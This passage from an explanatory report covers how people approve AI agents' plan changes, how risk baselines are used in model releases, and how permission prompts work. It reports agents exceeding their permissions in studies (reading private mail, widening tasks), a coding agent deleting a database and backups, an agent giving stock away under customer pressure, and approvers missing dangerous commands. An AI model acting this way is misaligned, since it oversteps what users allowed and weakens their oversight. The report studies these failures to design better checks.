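Cao and colleagues built the tasks as a stress test, with around six tempting shortcuts in each, so these rates don't measure how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use. During construction, they revised a task if agents took a shortcut in fewer than two of eight trial runs, and passed it to a human reviewer if the revisions didn't work. One of the two models in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate, perhaps partly because the researchers had revised the tasks until it took shortcuts.

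The limits were also often unwritten. A human reviewer checked 20 tasks and found no explicit prohibition in any. Priya might have been pleased with the invitations. An agent with a written list of three permitted systems has a clearer limit and might keep to it more often. In 6 of the 20 tasks, the reviewer also found faults in the intended way of finishing within the limits. Still, on 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one run finished without exceeding its permissions, so most of the excess was avoidable.

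The study's title calls this behaviour drift, but the researchers counted any run with at least one forbidden action, so a run with one large breach counted the same as a run with ten small ones. Agents tended to collect too much data in the first half of a run, and to widen or prolong the task in the second half. This order is consistent with one step leading to another, but it does not show that each step was small.

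### What reduced the excess

Cao and colleagues tried two common ways of organising an agent's work. In the first, called ReAct, the agent writes out its reasoning before each action and reads the result before continuing. In the second, one stage writes a plan and another carries it out, which resembles staged execution without an approver.

Having Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan before acting cut the rate at which it exceeded its permissions from 61% to 8%. But its completion rate fell from 93% to 24%, so much of the apparent improvement came from doing less. The share of runs that finished the task without exceeding permissions is a fairer measure, and it can be calculated from the published rates.

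| Model | No added structure | ReAct | Planning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37% | 46% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53% | 44% | 31% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% | 37% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 29% | 19% |

By this measure, ReAct helped one model and hurt three, and planning first hurt all four. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, limiting how much data an agent can collect early on and checking later whether the task is already complete.

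### When leaving the plan helps

Liu and colleagues' monitor for programming agents, described earlier, applies fixed rules and can block an action that skips a phase of the plan. A second, stronger model then advises the agent on its next step.

Without the monitor, 86% of runs on one set of software faults and 78% on another contained some unwanted pattern, broadly defined to include repeating an action or spending a long time in one phase. With the monitor on, the share of runs with more serious problems, such as skipping a phase or looping, fell from 56% to 34% on the first set and from 40% to 14% on the second. The agents also fixed more of the faults, by about 10 percentage points on average.

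Successful runs generally followed the plan more closely than failed ones. But the monitor sometimes increased work outside the plan, because the advising model recommended extra steps such as regression tests, which check that a patch has not broken something that used to work. The researchers judged these steps productive because the runs succeeded. That is weak evidence, since a run can succeed despite a useless step, but few software engineers would object to more testing. An approver who counted every departure as a fault would have discouraged these tests.

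Following a plan closely also doesn't help if the plan is wrong. The researchers compared their monitor with SAGE, an existing method in which a stronger model reviews a finished run and writes a new plan for another attempt. SAGE lowered the success rate for two of the three agents. In one case, the agent had fixed a fault under the original plan, but the new plan called for work in a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and eventually gave up.

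An agent also has to be able to see the plan to follow it. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, describes a game-playing agent that normally consults a plan stored outside the language model. When Arjmandi removed the store, the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0% to 100%. However, in the second case the software compiled the plan in the background and never showed it to the agent, so the agent's failure to follow it is unsurprising. The result also comes from two usable runs of one game, and the agent never completed a level with or without the store.

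### Documents altered over many edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) has the clearest measurements of a small change growing into a large one. The researchers gave 19 language models real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and sheet music, and asked for a series of 20 edits, arranged in pairs so that the second reversed the first. For example, a model might be asked to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original document after each pair.

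When a plan changes, its distance from the original usually includes both the changes the approver wanted and any errors. In this design the wanted changes cancel out, so any remaining difference is error. The researchers scored each document's similarity to the original, with 100 for a perfect match. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores after every pair of edits.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Largest average fall in one pair |
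|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 10.6 |

Suppose an approver looked only at these averages and accepted any pair of edits that lowered the score by less than 6 points. She would accept all ten pairs from Claude Opus 4.6 and finish nearly 27 points below the original. If she compared the documents with the original, she would see the loss as it built up.

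The averages may misrepresent individual documents, though. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as "sparse but severe". If one document in ten loses 30 points and the other nine lose nothing, the average falls by only 3. Someone comparing the damaged document with its previous version would immediately see a large change. So the steady decline in the averages does not prove that each document deteriorated by small steps. A current-state comparison of individual documents might catch many of the worst errors.

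Early scores were also a poor guide to final scores. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty. Giving four of the models tools for reading files, writing them and running code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average, although the researchers used only a basic set-up. Results also varied by field, and 17 of the 19 models made almost no errors in the programming language Python. The models tested date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

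The user requested all twenty edits in this experiment, but a user who never checked the results would have authorised the work without agreeing to the errors.

### Changes that show only over time

Reports of real incidents include behaviour that tests lasting a few minutes or hours can miss. Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents and found 56 in which an agent's behaviour had moved away from its intended role or the user's wishes over repeated interactions. In one, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give away stock, and it eventually set prices to zero and went broke. Wang and colleagues note that the change appeared in the accumulated results rather than in any one exchange. Someone comparing each day's prices with the previous day's could have missed it, but a comparison with the original aim of making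 a profit would have shown it clearly.

The vending agent was in effect an approver, since its customers made requests and it granted them. It is one of the few documented cases in which a series of concessions added up to something the agent's owners would surely have refused. But it is a single case, and nobody ran the same business with an agent that saw its original targets beside each request. Some of the agent's decisions, such as buying a live fish, were also strange on their own.

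The 44 incidents of permissions that outlasted their purpose, which include Kiro's, need a different check. Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners made them private. Comparing the old permissions with the new ones would have shown that the owners had withdrawn access, but not that the assistant could still retrieve the material. Discovering that required testing what the assistant could actually do.

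If a developer tested a new model before release and found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, that could be reason enough to delay the release. It would not be evidence that the model departs from plans by small steps, because one large action can take a model outside its scope as easily as a series of small ones. A fixed limit on what the agent can reach would stop a single large action, but if amendments widen the authorised scope, they widen the limit too.

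### Changes approved one at a time

None of the experiments above included a person or system that received a series of amendments and could refuse them. They show that agents often act outside a standard path, a user's request or a written plan when nobody is asked to approve it, but not how far a plan moves when an approver has to agree to each change. The studies of human approvers described earlier don't show this either, since none of them involved amendments to a plan.

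The results suggest what kind of requests an approver would receive. If the software had blocked each unauthorised action in the meeting-poll task and asked Priya for permission, she might have received separate requests to look up the voters, send invitations and save a summary. Each would have widened the task for a plausible reason. If agents usually ask for more and seldom offer to give anything up, the changes will accumulate instead of cancelling out. Whether Priya would have agreed to all three requests is unknown.

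An experiment on this would need tasks where the first plan is incomplete, so that the agent has good reasons to ask for changes. Experts would decide in advance which amendments the task required and which were tempting but unnecessary. Approvers, divided into the groups proposed earlier, would then receive the agent's requests over several days, either gradually or all at once, and with or without the original plan in view. The software would keep every version of the plan and a separate record of the agent's actions, so that researchers could tell approved changes from ones the agent made without asking.

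The researchers would also need a better measure of success than how little the plan had changed, because an approver who refused every change would score best by that measure. They could ask independent reviewers who had not seen the amendments whether they would approve the final plan as a new one, and record whether the agent completed the task. Some tasks should start with a poor plan, so that the experiment does not favour approvers who keep close to the original. If 40% of approvers accepted an excessive final plan when they saw only the latest version, and 25% did when shown the original, the researchers would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

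An agent that learns which requests succeed may also start to divide large requests into small ones, as the contractor did in the earlier example. Researchers could test this by training one agent with an approver who limits the size of each amendment and another with an approver who limits the total change, then comparing the sizes of the agents' requests.

Companies that keep records of agents' requests could begin with a simpler study, comparing the first and last approved plans for each completed task and counting the amendments between them. This would show how often large changes build up from small approvals, but not whether the approvers would have refused the same changes in a single request.

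## Should a new AI model be judged against the last one or against a fixed date?

Deciding to release a new AI model is much like approving an amendment. The company can ask how much more dangerous the model would make the world as it is now, or how much the danger has grown since some earlier date. But a competitor can change what is already available by releasing its own model, whereas nobody in the customer-records example could change the plan without the head of operations' approval.

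### Marginal risk and its baselines

*Marginal risk* is the risk that an action or AI model adds to a stated baseline, and *absolute risk* is the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four baselines that a developer might use.

| Baseline | What the developer asks |
|---|---|
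| Human performance | How does the model compare with people doing the same task? |
| An earlier date | How much more risk is there than with the technology of 2023, for example? |
| The developer's previous model | How much riskier is this version than the last? |
| A competitor's model | How much does this model add to what people can already use? |

Unlike a fixed date, the baselines in the last two rows move as companies release new models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with older safety-critical industries, most of which check systems against set criteria and a stable baseline.

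### Small increases and a large total

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, describes two kinds of baseline. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper warns that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model may look safe compared with the ones before it while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

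As a hypothetical example, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 1% with 2023 technology, and each new model adds 0.3 percentage points. One rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.5 points to the present risk. Another allows releases until the risk is 2 points above its 2023 level.

| Release | Total yearly risk | Added by this model | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
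| 1st | 1.3% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 6th | 2.8% | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 7th | 3.1% | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 10th | 4.0% | 0.3 points | 3.0 points |

Judging each model against the last one allows all ten releases, while judging it against a fixed date stops the seventh. If five companies released two models each, every company could truthfully say that it had added only 0.6 points. A company whose next model would add 0.8 points could also pass the comparison with the last model by first releasing a version with half the improvement.

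A comparison with 2023 would also count increases in risk that AI did not cause, for instance if cheaper laboratory equipment made biological attacks easier. An inaction baseline, meaning today's world without modern AI, would leave these out, but somebody would have to estimate what that world would be like.

The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. It recommends that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation matters because refusing the seventh model would leave the other six in use, and developers can't take back any that people have already downloaded.

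### What company policies said about competitors

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they would manage the most serious risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Most frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs particular safeguards.

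| Company | Policy in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
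| Meta | Treated a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | Asked whether a model gave material help beyond other public research or tools, which might include other models |

Meta's test could have a strange result if the company applied it literally. If two companies each released a model that could help someone carry out the same attack, neither model would count as critical, because the attack would still be possible with the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

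The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy dropped a statement that the company's adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered the company's score for defining acceptable risk, partly because the new version let the company use marginal risk relative to competitors to justify releasing a model.

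OpenAI attached the most conditions to relaxing its safeguards. It had to confirm rigorously that the other developer's system existed, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

If every developer made that last promise and judged the others correctly, none could start a race to the bottom, because each could relax its safeguards only after another had become laxer. But a race could still start if one developer hadn't made the promise or misjudged another. Suppose two companies each block 95% of dangerous requests. The first wrongly believes that the second blocks only 85%, and relaxes its own safeguards to 90%. The second correctly sees this and relaxes to 91%. Both companies are now less safe, though each believes it has kept the promise.

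Williams and colleagues say such mistakes are likely because companies find it hard to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it was sure the model needed them. A competitor's model is harder to judge because its developer may keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always infer them from the model's behaviour. Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to think its competitors are careless.

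### When relaxing safeguards would leave the total unchanged

Even a correct assessment of a competitor doesn't show that a company can safely copy it. The argument is most plausible for deliberate misuse, where an attacker may need only one suitable model. Suppose a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold if a second company is to relax its safeguards on an equally capable model without adding to the risk:

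- The terrorist must know that the first model can help. The researchers call this questionable, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and he may try a better-known model instead.
- He must be able to switch to it easily. This is also questionable, since a model that he has to download and run himself may need expensive computers.
- The two models together must be no more useful to him than one. They consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths.

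The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot that does the same still adds to the harm, because the number of people harmed depends on how many use either one.

It may be weaker still for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Each new model is another chance for this to happen, and Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models could exchange code and strategies.

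### The case for marginal assessment

These critics still think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure. Catastrophes are rare, and there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, but a developer can often tell which of two models would help an attacker more. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Evaluators often can't score the two against correct answers, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to check or remain unknown. This is especially common when the existing process is old and people consider it safe by convention.

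Marginal assessment also accounts for what a decision can achieve. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, a company that withholds its own may prevent little misuse while depriving its customers of something useful.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the six companies in the table above, compares fixed standards with marginal ones in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. It warns that a fixed standard could disadvantage careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international agreement. But it also warns that marginal assessment can let small increases in risk add up, which it calls "risk creep". The warning about risk creep is more notable because the Forum's members have a commercial interest in flexible rules. The Forum considers the choice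 an open question.

A company can also use both. In the Forum's account, Anthropic measured a model's risk without safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider which safeguards to require if a competitor did without them. With the fixed baseline, the company could still see how much risk had increased since 2023, even if it later decided to relax its safeguards.

Comparing each new model with the last one can rule out any decline in safety. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If ten systems in a row pass, the tenth is at least as safe as the first. Risk can rise over time only if the rule tolerates small increases, or if evaluators approve systems with increases they cannot measure. Both are likely with AI models,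 since more capable models often bring new risks and the tests are imprecise.

### Why a small marginal risk can be misleading

Critics of marginal assessment reply that other people's recklessness does not excuse one's own. A laboratory whose poor security might start a pandemic is not entitled to keep operating just because another laboratory is equally careless. Williams and colleagues similarly doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

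Critics also point out that there are only a few leading AI developers, so each may be responsible for a substantial part of the total risk. This is more accurate when the risks are small. If each developer has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, a third developer joining the first two would add a smaller share of the total risk when that chance is large.

| Chance for each developer | Total with two | Total with three | Added by the third |
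|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 points |
| 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

If each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third accounts for about a third of the total risk. If each has an 80% chance, the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, because a catastrophe was almost certain anyway. A developer that looked only at the last column would therefore find it easier to justify joining at 80% than at 50%. If the developers use similar technology, their risks are not independent, and the third may appear to add even less.

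The figure of 3.2 points is still correct for a third developer whose decision doesn't affect the other two. But all three could reason this way and go ahead, even though they would have avoided the catastrophe by all stopping. A regulator, or a group of companies negotiating an agreement, can change what all three do, so it needs to look at the total.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines. Exposure at any two would have caused his disease, so each mine's owner could argue that protecting him would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. The researchers suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, especially if a company recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had none.

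### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that Williams and colleagues examined. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8 provides for risk reports and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to thezvi's commentary on the rewritten policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports describe the overall risk every three to six months. In them, Anthropic is supposed to be candid about a model that poses a risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

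This differs from reporting only how each model compares with the last, but disclosing the total doesn't limit it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic can signal in a report that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high and still proceed. If the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

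### The European code's reference model

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. That chapter, set out in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a company to assess a model's risks in full before placing it on the market and to decide whether they are acceptable. This is a whole-plan test, although the company itself must set and justify the criteria beforehand.

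Under the code, the company must also update its report to the EU's AI Office if something, such as new abilities or access to more tools, materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the company deliberately makes such a change to a model, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change. It measures the change from the position it justified in its last report, so several small updates can together require a new assessment.

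For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception is for models whose abilities, tendencies and permitted uses of tools have not changed since the last report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an AI research organisation, interprets this as a duty to repeat the full assessment every six months. It also quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which anything a company develops from the same large initial training run counts as the same model, so a company can't escape these duties by renaming an updated version.

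A company can do less work on a "similarly safe or safer model". For example, it doesn't have to appoint independent outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report. To qualify, the model must be similar to a "safe reference model". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, lists three conditions for a reference model:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report.
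- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company can disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk, but it must know of no other difference that could materially increase it.

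Suppose model A has completed the full assessment and scores 60 on a test of dangerous abilities. Model B scores 61, and the company uses the exemptions because the difference is minor. Model C then scores 62. The company can't use B as the reference because B has not completed the full assessment, so it has to compare C with A or assess C fully. If it could use B, C would qualify for the exemptions too, and a long series of models could move far from A without outside evaluation.

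The code implies, but does not state, that a model like B can't be a reference. It requires a reference to have had a full assessment, and if A stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another reference for B or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. On this reading, the code prevents the kind of chain that led to the metal hip implants. One weakness is that models from before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, much as devices from before 1976 could start a chain of predicates.

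The second condition also makes it hard for a company to use a competitor's model as a reference unless it can inspect that model closely. For security against theft, however, the code explicitly allows a moving baseline. A company does not have to follow the code's security commitments for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since thieves would gain little by stealing it. But as the best downloadable models improve, companies can stop protecting increasingly capable models of their own.

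## Which comparison should an approver of staged AI execution be required to make?

Suppose the agent in the customer-records example has spent $18,000 when it sends its tenth amendment. An economist would tell the head of operations to ignore that money because it is a sunk cost, which she can't recover whatever she decides. She should compare only her two remaining options, paying another $3,600 to finish or stopping with the records split across two databases. On this view, the $10,000 in the original plan is irrelevant to her choice, and the current state is the right baseline.

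Two other arguments support current-state comparison. The original plan may rest on mistakes or outdated facts, so a comparison with it may mostly measure how bad the first estimate was. A full comparison also takes time and can flag changes the approver has already accepted for good reasons. From the fourth amendment on, every request would include a warning to the head of operations that the plan was more than 30% over its original cost. She might reopen settled questions each time, or learn to ignore the warning.

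### Replies to the case for the current state

The sunk-cost argument is correct if finishing really will cost $3,600. The amendments so far are a reason to doubt that figure, because each has raised the plan's total cost by 8%. If two more amendments do the same, the plan will cost about $25,200, and she will have another $7,200 to pay instead of $3,600. If finishing is worth $5,000 more to the company than stopping, she should continue if the remaining cost is $3,600 but stop if it is $7,200. So an approver who rightly ignores money already spent still needs the earlier versions of the plan to predict what finishing will cost.

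Past spending also matters because it counts toward what the company authorised. If the head of operations can approve projects only up to $15,000, she can't approve a $21,600 project, even though finishing it is now the cheapest option. That decision belongs to someone with the authority to approve that amount, who may well agree to finish.

A series of decisions can also lose money even if each one correctly ignores sunk costs. Suppose the finished database is worth $15,000 to the company and a half-finished one is worth nothing. The sixth amendment raises the plan's total cost to about $15,900, more than the database is worth. But if the agent has already spent $8,000, finishing costs only another $7,900, so the approver should let it continue. The same reasoning can justify each later amendment, and the company ends up paying $21,600 for a $15,000 database. To avoid the loss, the approver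 would have had to consider how far the cost might rise while stopping would still have wasted little.

The original plan may be mistaken, but an approver can look at it without enforcing it. She can also reduce the chance of a mistake by first authorising limited exploration, as Zhou and Zhang suggest. The agent then uses what it learns to look for a plan within its existing permissions, and asks separately for any others it needs. The head of operations could have paid a few hundred dollars for a read-only survey of the company's systems before approving the main plan. The survey would probably have found the duplicate entries and the addresses in the billing system, though it could not have predicted a later rise in prices.

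An approver can read "116% over the original" beside "8% over the last version" in a few seconds. A full review takes much longer, but she needs one only when the plan has changed a great deal. Repeated alarms are a more serious problem than the time a comparison takes, and the choice of rule affects how many she receives.

### What the original baseline leaves out

Distance from the original plan measures how much the plan has changed, not whether the changes are harmful. A $13,600 plan that moves every address correctly may be much better than a $10,000 plan that loses a fifth of them, so penalizing every change would discourage good replanning.

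A plan can also get worse while its cost stays the same. The agent could keep to $10,000 by moving only the customers who bought something in the past year. The original baseline therefore has to include what the plan will deliver, and a request has to report changes to that as well as to cost and permissions.

Because of these limits, a plan that passes a threshold over the original should be reviewed rather than automatically refused. The original baseline helps the approver decide when to look again at the whole plan, but it doesn't show whether the plan is still a good one.

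### What the whole-plan test adds and costs

The whole-plan test directly checks whether the plan is still worth approving, but it takes the most work. The head of operations would have to find out what other vendors charge, what each of the 9 systems contains and whether the agent still needs all of them. If she did this for every amendment, she would probably stop doing it properly. The US Department of Agriculture's attempt at zero-base budgeting shows that such a review can take a lot of staff time and change very little.

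Work already done makes the test harder to interpret, so she should answer two questions separately. Would she approve this plan if nobody had started it? Given what has happened, is finishing better than stopping? If she answers no and then yes, she should let the agent finish, but record that the plan has become one she would not have approved. The next approver would then know not to treat the plan as a model, and the company would have a reason to find out why its first estimate was so low.

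### Four rules applied to the customer-records plan

An organisation could adopt one of four rules. Under each, if a limit is passed, the amendment must wait until the head of operations has reviewed it. The 15% and 30% limits are the Nunn-McCurdy Act's thresholds for a significant breach.

| Rule | First amendment stopped | Amendments over a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Current state only, 15% limit | none | 0 of 10 |
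| Original only, 30% limit | 4th (36% over the original) | 7 of 10 |
| Both limits | 4th | 7 of 10 |
| Both limits, with a whole-plan test when either is passed | 4th | 7 of 10 |

The 15% limit would not stop this plan even after a hundred amendments of 8%. Any rule that limits the total stops it at the fourth amendment, when the plan costs about $13,600.

Using both limits makes no difference here, but it would if the changes were less regular. If the first amendment raised the cost by 20%, to $12,000, the limit on the original would allow it but the limit on the latest version would not. The same would happen if the head of operations had already cut the plan to $7,000 and the agent then asked for $10,500. That is only 5% more than the original but 50% more than the current plan, so it deserves an explanation.

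The whole-plan test changes what the head of operations has to do when an amendment is stopped, though it doesn't stop any more amendments. She has to decide whether a $13,600 plan is worth having, whereas without the test she could look at the 36%, remember that she agreed to most of it and approve the rest. She can probably still cancel the plan cheaply at that point.

Seven reviews in ten amendments is too many. She could instead do a whole-plan test only when the cost passes each further 30% of the original, at $13,000, $16,000, $19,000 and so on. She would then do three tests, at the fourth, seventh and ninth amendments. If she measured each 30% from the version she last reviewed, she would do only two, at the fourth and eighth, but the permitted growth would compound. After five reviews, the plan could cost 3.7 times the original amount, compared with 2.5 times if every step were 30%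 of the original.

The best of these rules therefore uses both limits, requiring a whole-plan test whenever a single amendment adds more than 15% and each time the plan grows by another 30% of the original. The case for it rests on arithmetic, and nobody has tested these rules on people approving an AI agent's plan. Congress chose the 15% and 30% figures for weapons, so an organisation should set lower limits where mistakes are serious and higher ones where first estimates are usually rough.

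All four rules would miss the vendor who begins to offer the same service for $5,000, because the plan has not changed. To find such alternatives, the head of operations also needs to review the plan on fixed dates or when she learns of a relevant event.

### Changes that percentages miss

An agent may access a new system at almost no cost, so a limit on cost will not reveal the access. Cao and colleagues give the example of an agent drafting a follow-up e-mail. It already has the contact details it needs, but it also reads the customer's private history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The extra cost is trivial, but the agent has read correspondence that nobody offered it.

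Measuring growth in the number of systems as a percentage doesn't help much, because each added system is a smaller percentage increase than the last. Going from 3 systems to 4 is a 33% increase, but going from 8 to 9 is only 12.5%. A 15% limit on each increase would block the first four additions in the customer-records plan and allow the last two, although the agent could do more damage by then. A count also gives the payroll system the same weight as the list of meeting rooms.

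A better rule is that some changes always need specific approval, whatever they cost. The four kinds of excess that Cao and colleagues measured suggest a list:

- access to a new kind of data
- use of a tool for a new purpose
- effects on people or records outside the original request
- permissions or scheduled actions that continue after the task ends

A permission may also allow more than its name suggests. In one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified, a coding agent used an access token that a company had issued to manage its web domains. The token also allowed the agent to destroy live systems, and it deleted the company's main database and backups in about nine seconds. A request for "domain management access" would have looked harmless under either comparison, so the approver would have needed to know what the token allowed.

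### What current products show

Most commercial agents ask users to approve the next action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve some actions while the agent was working. Some prompts offered little more than a choice to allow the action or not. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, showed the text of each command by default and, for file changes, a *diff* showing what the agent would add and remove. Devin, another programming agent, asked the user to approve a plan first and the finished code later.

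Many products also let the user choose "always allow", which permanently widens what the agent can do. In most of them, permissions could grow during a session but not shrink. None showed the user all the permissions that had built up over a session, which an approver would need to see to compare the agent's current access with what she first granted.

Withdrawing a permission can be difficult too. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way within the app to revoke a folder permission they had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. A new session started without the access, but an old session still had it when they reopened it. Companies update these products often, so some of these details may already have changed. Of the 21 proposed permission systems the paper also reviewed, only six clearly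 let users change or revoke permissions later.

Design advice has the same gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval screen include a plain summary of the action, a signal of how hard it is to undo, and a panel with the agent's reasoning and earlier steps. It doesn't list the original plan or the total change from it. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard for storing what agents remember, shows a reviewer how each new memory differs from the current state and asks for approval. It compares this process to code review.

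In code review on GitHub, a widely used platform for sharing code, a reviewer can see every change a programmer proposes to the main version, or only the changes made since her last review. A project can also require a new approval if the programmer adds something after the first approval. Agent products could copy this choice of views.

Liu and colleagues designed the chemistry laboratory's software to compare every measurement the agent submits with the wells, method and budget on the approval card, without asking the researcher again. An approver can leave this sort of comparison to software as long as the limits stay fixed, but she has to think about it when someone proposes to change them.

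### Whether approvers read what they see

Adding the original plan to a request will achieve little if the approver doesn't read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

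A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Human testers caught a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 trials, or 13.6%, according to Anthropic figures reported by the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was removing most prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly, but a decline this large is hard to dismiss.

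Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. This would favour reviewing whole plans at a few checkpoints. But users may also reject plans more often because rejecting a draft plan is the normal way to ask for changes.

People who use such agents at work describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. However, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited participants partly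 through their own contacts and social media. The results suggest putting new access at the top of a request, where a reader who skims will see it.

The researchers also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference. If the head of operations has approved nine amendments, the software should not assume that she would approve the tenth, because she may simply be tired.

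Even people who see every request in plain language approve many actions outside the task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. Each participant used one of three systems.

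| System | Out-of-task actions that reached the user | Share of these the user approved |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 238 | 40% |
| AI reviewer passes doubtful actions to the user | 308 | 46% |
| User sets standing rules in advance | 199 | 67% |

People who set their own rules did not protect themselves better. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until later, and then approved more of the out-of-task actions they saw than the other groups did. This result is harder to interpret, because their rules determined which actions they saw and Yan recruited some of this group separately. The money and messages were also imaginary, and a participant may have wanted the lounge pass. Still, the result suggests that an "ask" rule doesn't protect someone who tends to say yes.

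The wording of approval prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems and found 80 in which actions went ahead under automatic approval, and 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

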